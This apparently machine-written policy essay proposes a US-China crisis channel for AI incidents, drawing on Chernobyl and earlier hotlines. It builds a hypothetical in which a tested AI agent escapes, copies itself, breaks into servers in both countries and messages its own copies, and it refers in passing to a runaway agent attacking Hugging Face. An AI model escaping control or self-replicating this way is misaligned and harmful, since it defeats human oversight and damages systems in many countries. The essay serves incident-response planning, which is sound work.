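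Sweden in 1986 and Europe in 2017 had instruments that could detect radioactive releases. No comparable network exists for AI. A runaway agent may leave traces in the logs of thousands of companies, but those companies would have to recognise the traces and compare them. A government therefore has a better chance of keeping an AI accident secret, and less reason to admit it early.

A government also can't report what its companies haven't told it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even the 15 days that California allows for most reports would give an agent time to reach systems in many countries.

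### Will anyone answer?

In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan island, the US ambassador struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials who would talk. The United States and China opened a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008.

The new link didn't end the problem. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, right after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister. China refused, saying Washington hadn't created the right atmosphere. Military contacts resumed only after Xi and President Joe Biden met that November.

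Some calls have worked. General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Li took both calls, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming. Supporters of an AI channel want to prevent a very similar kind of misunderstanding.

The difference seems political. China took calls that offered reassurance but refused one during a public quarrel. An AI channel could have the same problem. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved in Shenzhen. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January. At the September summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries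 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Keeping AI warnings separate from that military link would be safer, because a government could then suspend one in protest without losing the other.

The United Nations has a more modest system, a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. Since May 2024, it has listed diplomats and technical specialists whom other governments can reach in an emergency. Membership is voluntary, and more than 100 countries had joined by 2025. The UN sends the contacts a test message about every six months to see whether they reply.

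These tests find dead email addresses and officials who have changed jobs, and they continue even when members are quarrelling, but they can't show whether a country would answer an accusation. To make answering easier, a 2021 report by UN experts on state behaviour in cyberspace says that acknowledging a notice doesn't imply agreement with its contents. The US-China channel could adopt the same rule without disadvantage to either country.

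### Announcing an event and explaining its cause

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up three channels for communicating about cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical signs of attacks. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had passed on arms control notices since the 1980s, would carry urgent questions about incidents. A secure telephone line would connect a White House official with one at Russia's Security Council.

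The best-known use of the link came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration sent a message through the nuclear centres to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia received it and gave a noncommittal reply. The link worked technically and let Washington deliver a clear warning in private, but it couldn't make Russia admit anything, let alone explain how its hackers had got in.

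Chernobyl shows why a state's explanation of an accident deserves more suspicion than its announcement that one has happened. In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident mostly on the reactor's operators. In 1992, an IAEA advisory group revised its own report, which had relied on that account, and gave much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design. Other countries could confirm the release of radiation with their own instruments within days, but correcting the explanation took years.

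Governments can treat announcements and technical explanations differently. An announcement covers when and where an event happened, who may be affected and what they can do now. It loses most of its value within hours, and the other side can often check it. A technical explanation covers how an agent escaped or which flaw it used. It is harder to check and stays useful for months, to attackers as well as defenders. Rival states should use their shared channel to send announcements quickly and leave most explanations to the companies that can make repairs.

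Warning others sometimes means sharing part of the cause. Under the nuclear convention, states are asked to report the cause of an accident as far as it helps others predict the release. In the equivalent AI warning, a state would disclose that an agent is copying itself using stolen passwords, so that victims could change them, but not how the agent first got out of its test.

### An agent loose in both countries

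Suppose Larkfield is testing an agent built on Heron in the United States. The agent escapes, breaks into servers in both countries and starts leaving messages for other copies of itself. The shortest message that would help China might read:

> 3 March, 14:20 UTC. An AI agent that an American company was testing has escaped and is breaking into computers in both countries. The US government did not direct it. Its copies communicate through the two network addresses below. Please block them and keep records of any contact with them. We are doing the same. We will write again by 18:20 UTC. Our duty officer's number is below.

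Chinese engineers could start blocking the addresses within minutes and search their logs for machines that had contacted those addresses. They could also check the American account against the logs. If the agent was also attacking American hospitals, for instance, a deliberate attack on China would look less likely. Officials would know when the next message was promised, and so how long they could reasonably wait before assuming the worst.

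The message leaves out a good deal, and both governments would have more to hide as the exchange went on.

| Detail | Who would want to leave it out, and why | Can the other side manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent escaped | The US, because others could free agents in the same way | Yes |
| The flaw it uses to break in | The US, because the flaw is useful for spying until someone repairs it | For a few hours, but the software's maker needs it at once |
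| The names of Larkfield and Heron | The US, to protect the company | Usually, though the name may help to identify its traffic |
| Which Chinese machines the US has seen it on | The US, because this could expose American spying | Yes, but the search takes longer |
| Which Chinese organisations it entered | China, because this reveals weak networks | Yes, unless the agent is attacking the US from there |
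| Records of the agent's activity in China | China, because they may expose its monitoring, and it may want to study them | Not if they are the only way to find the remaining copies |

Larkfield should report the flaw to the company that makes the affected software, as in any coordinated disclosure. If that company is Chinese, the Chinese government may learn of the flaw within two days anyway under China's reporting rule, so Larkfield would want the company to fix it quickly.

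How much the message matters depends on where the model runs. If the agent has to call Heron on Larkfield's own computers for every decision, Larkfield can cut it off and end most of the danger before diplomats are involved. The case is harder if the agent has copied Heron's files to a server in Shenzhen. China needs the server's address to shut the copy down, but the address would also show it where to find an American company's most valuable model. Washington might ask China to switch off the server without saying what is on it, but the request would make anyone curious. If the copy was attacking hospitals, sending the address would probably still be right, since the agent could pass the files on to anyone.

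China could first reply with a single line saying when it received the message and when it will send its next one. If China had found the agent first, it could send almost the same message, replacing the denial with a question about ownership.

### What a first test would need to show

A useful exercise would begin unannounced, at night or on a public holiday in the receiving country, and end only when an engineer had acted on the alert by blocking an address. A planned call between two ministers would test only the phone line. Each government could set up a harmless address for the exercise, then the two could check which networks still connected to it after the alert. Each side should have a turn as sender.

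The organisers should time every step separately. If a test message took 9 hours to get from Larkfield to the US government, 20 minutes to reach Beijing and 15 hours to reach the companies that run the affected servers, a faster link between the capitals would save at most 20 minutes. Test messages also need a clear label that never appears on real ones. When a Slovenian nuclear plant leaked coolant in 2008, officials alerted Austria on a form meant for exercises.

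One successful test is weak evidence of reliability. Even if the other side answered ten unannounced calls in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The two governments could run a small test every month and publish the response times without revealing anything about any model. The most informative results would come from months when Washington had just tightened chip controls or Beijing had cancelled other talks.

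The first real use of a warning channel would need to show that a government will send bad news before somebody else discovers it. Investigators could later compare when the warning was sent with when the company, and then its government, first knew of the danger. They could also check whether the warning was accurate, and whether the recipient used it for defence or to look for the model. If the warning arrived only after the victims had traced the agent, the channel would have achieved little more than Soviet television did on the evening of 28 April 1986, when it reported the Chernobyl accident after Sweden had detected the radiation.
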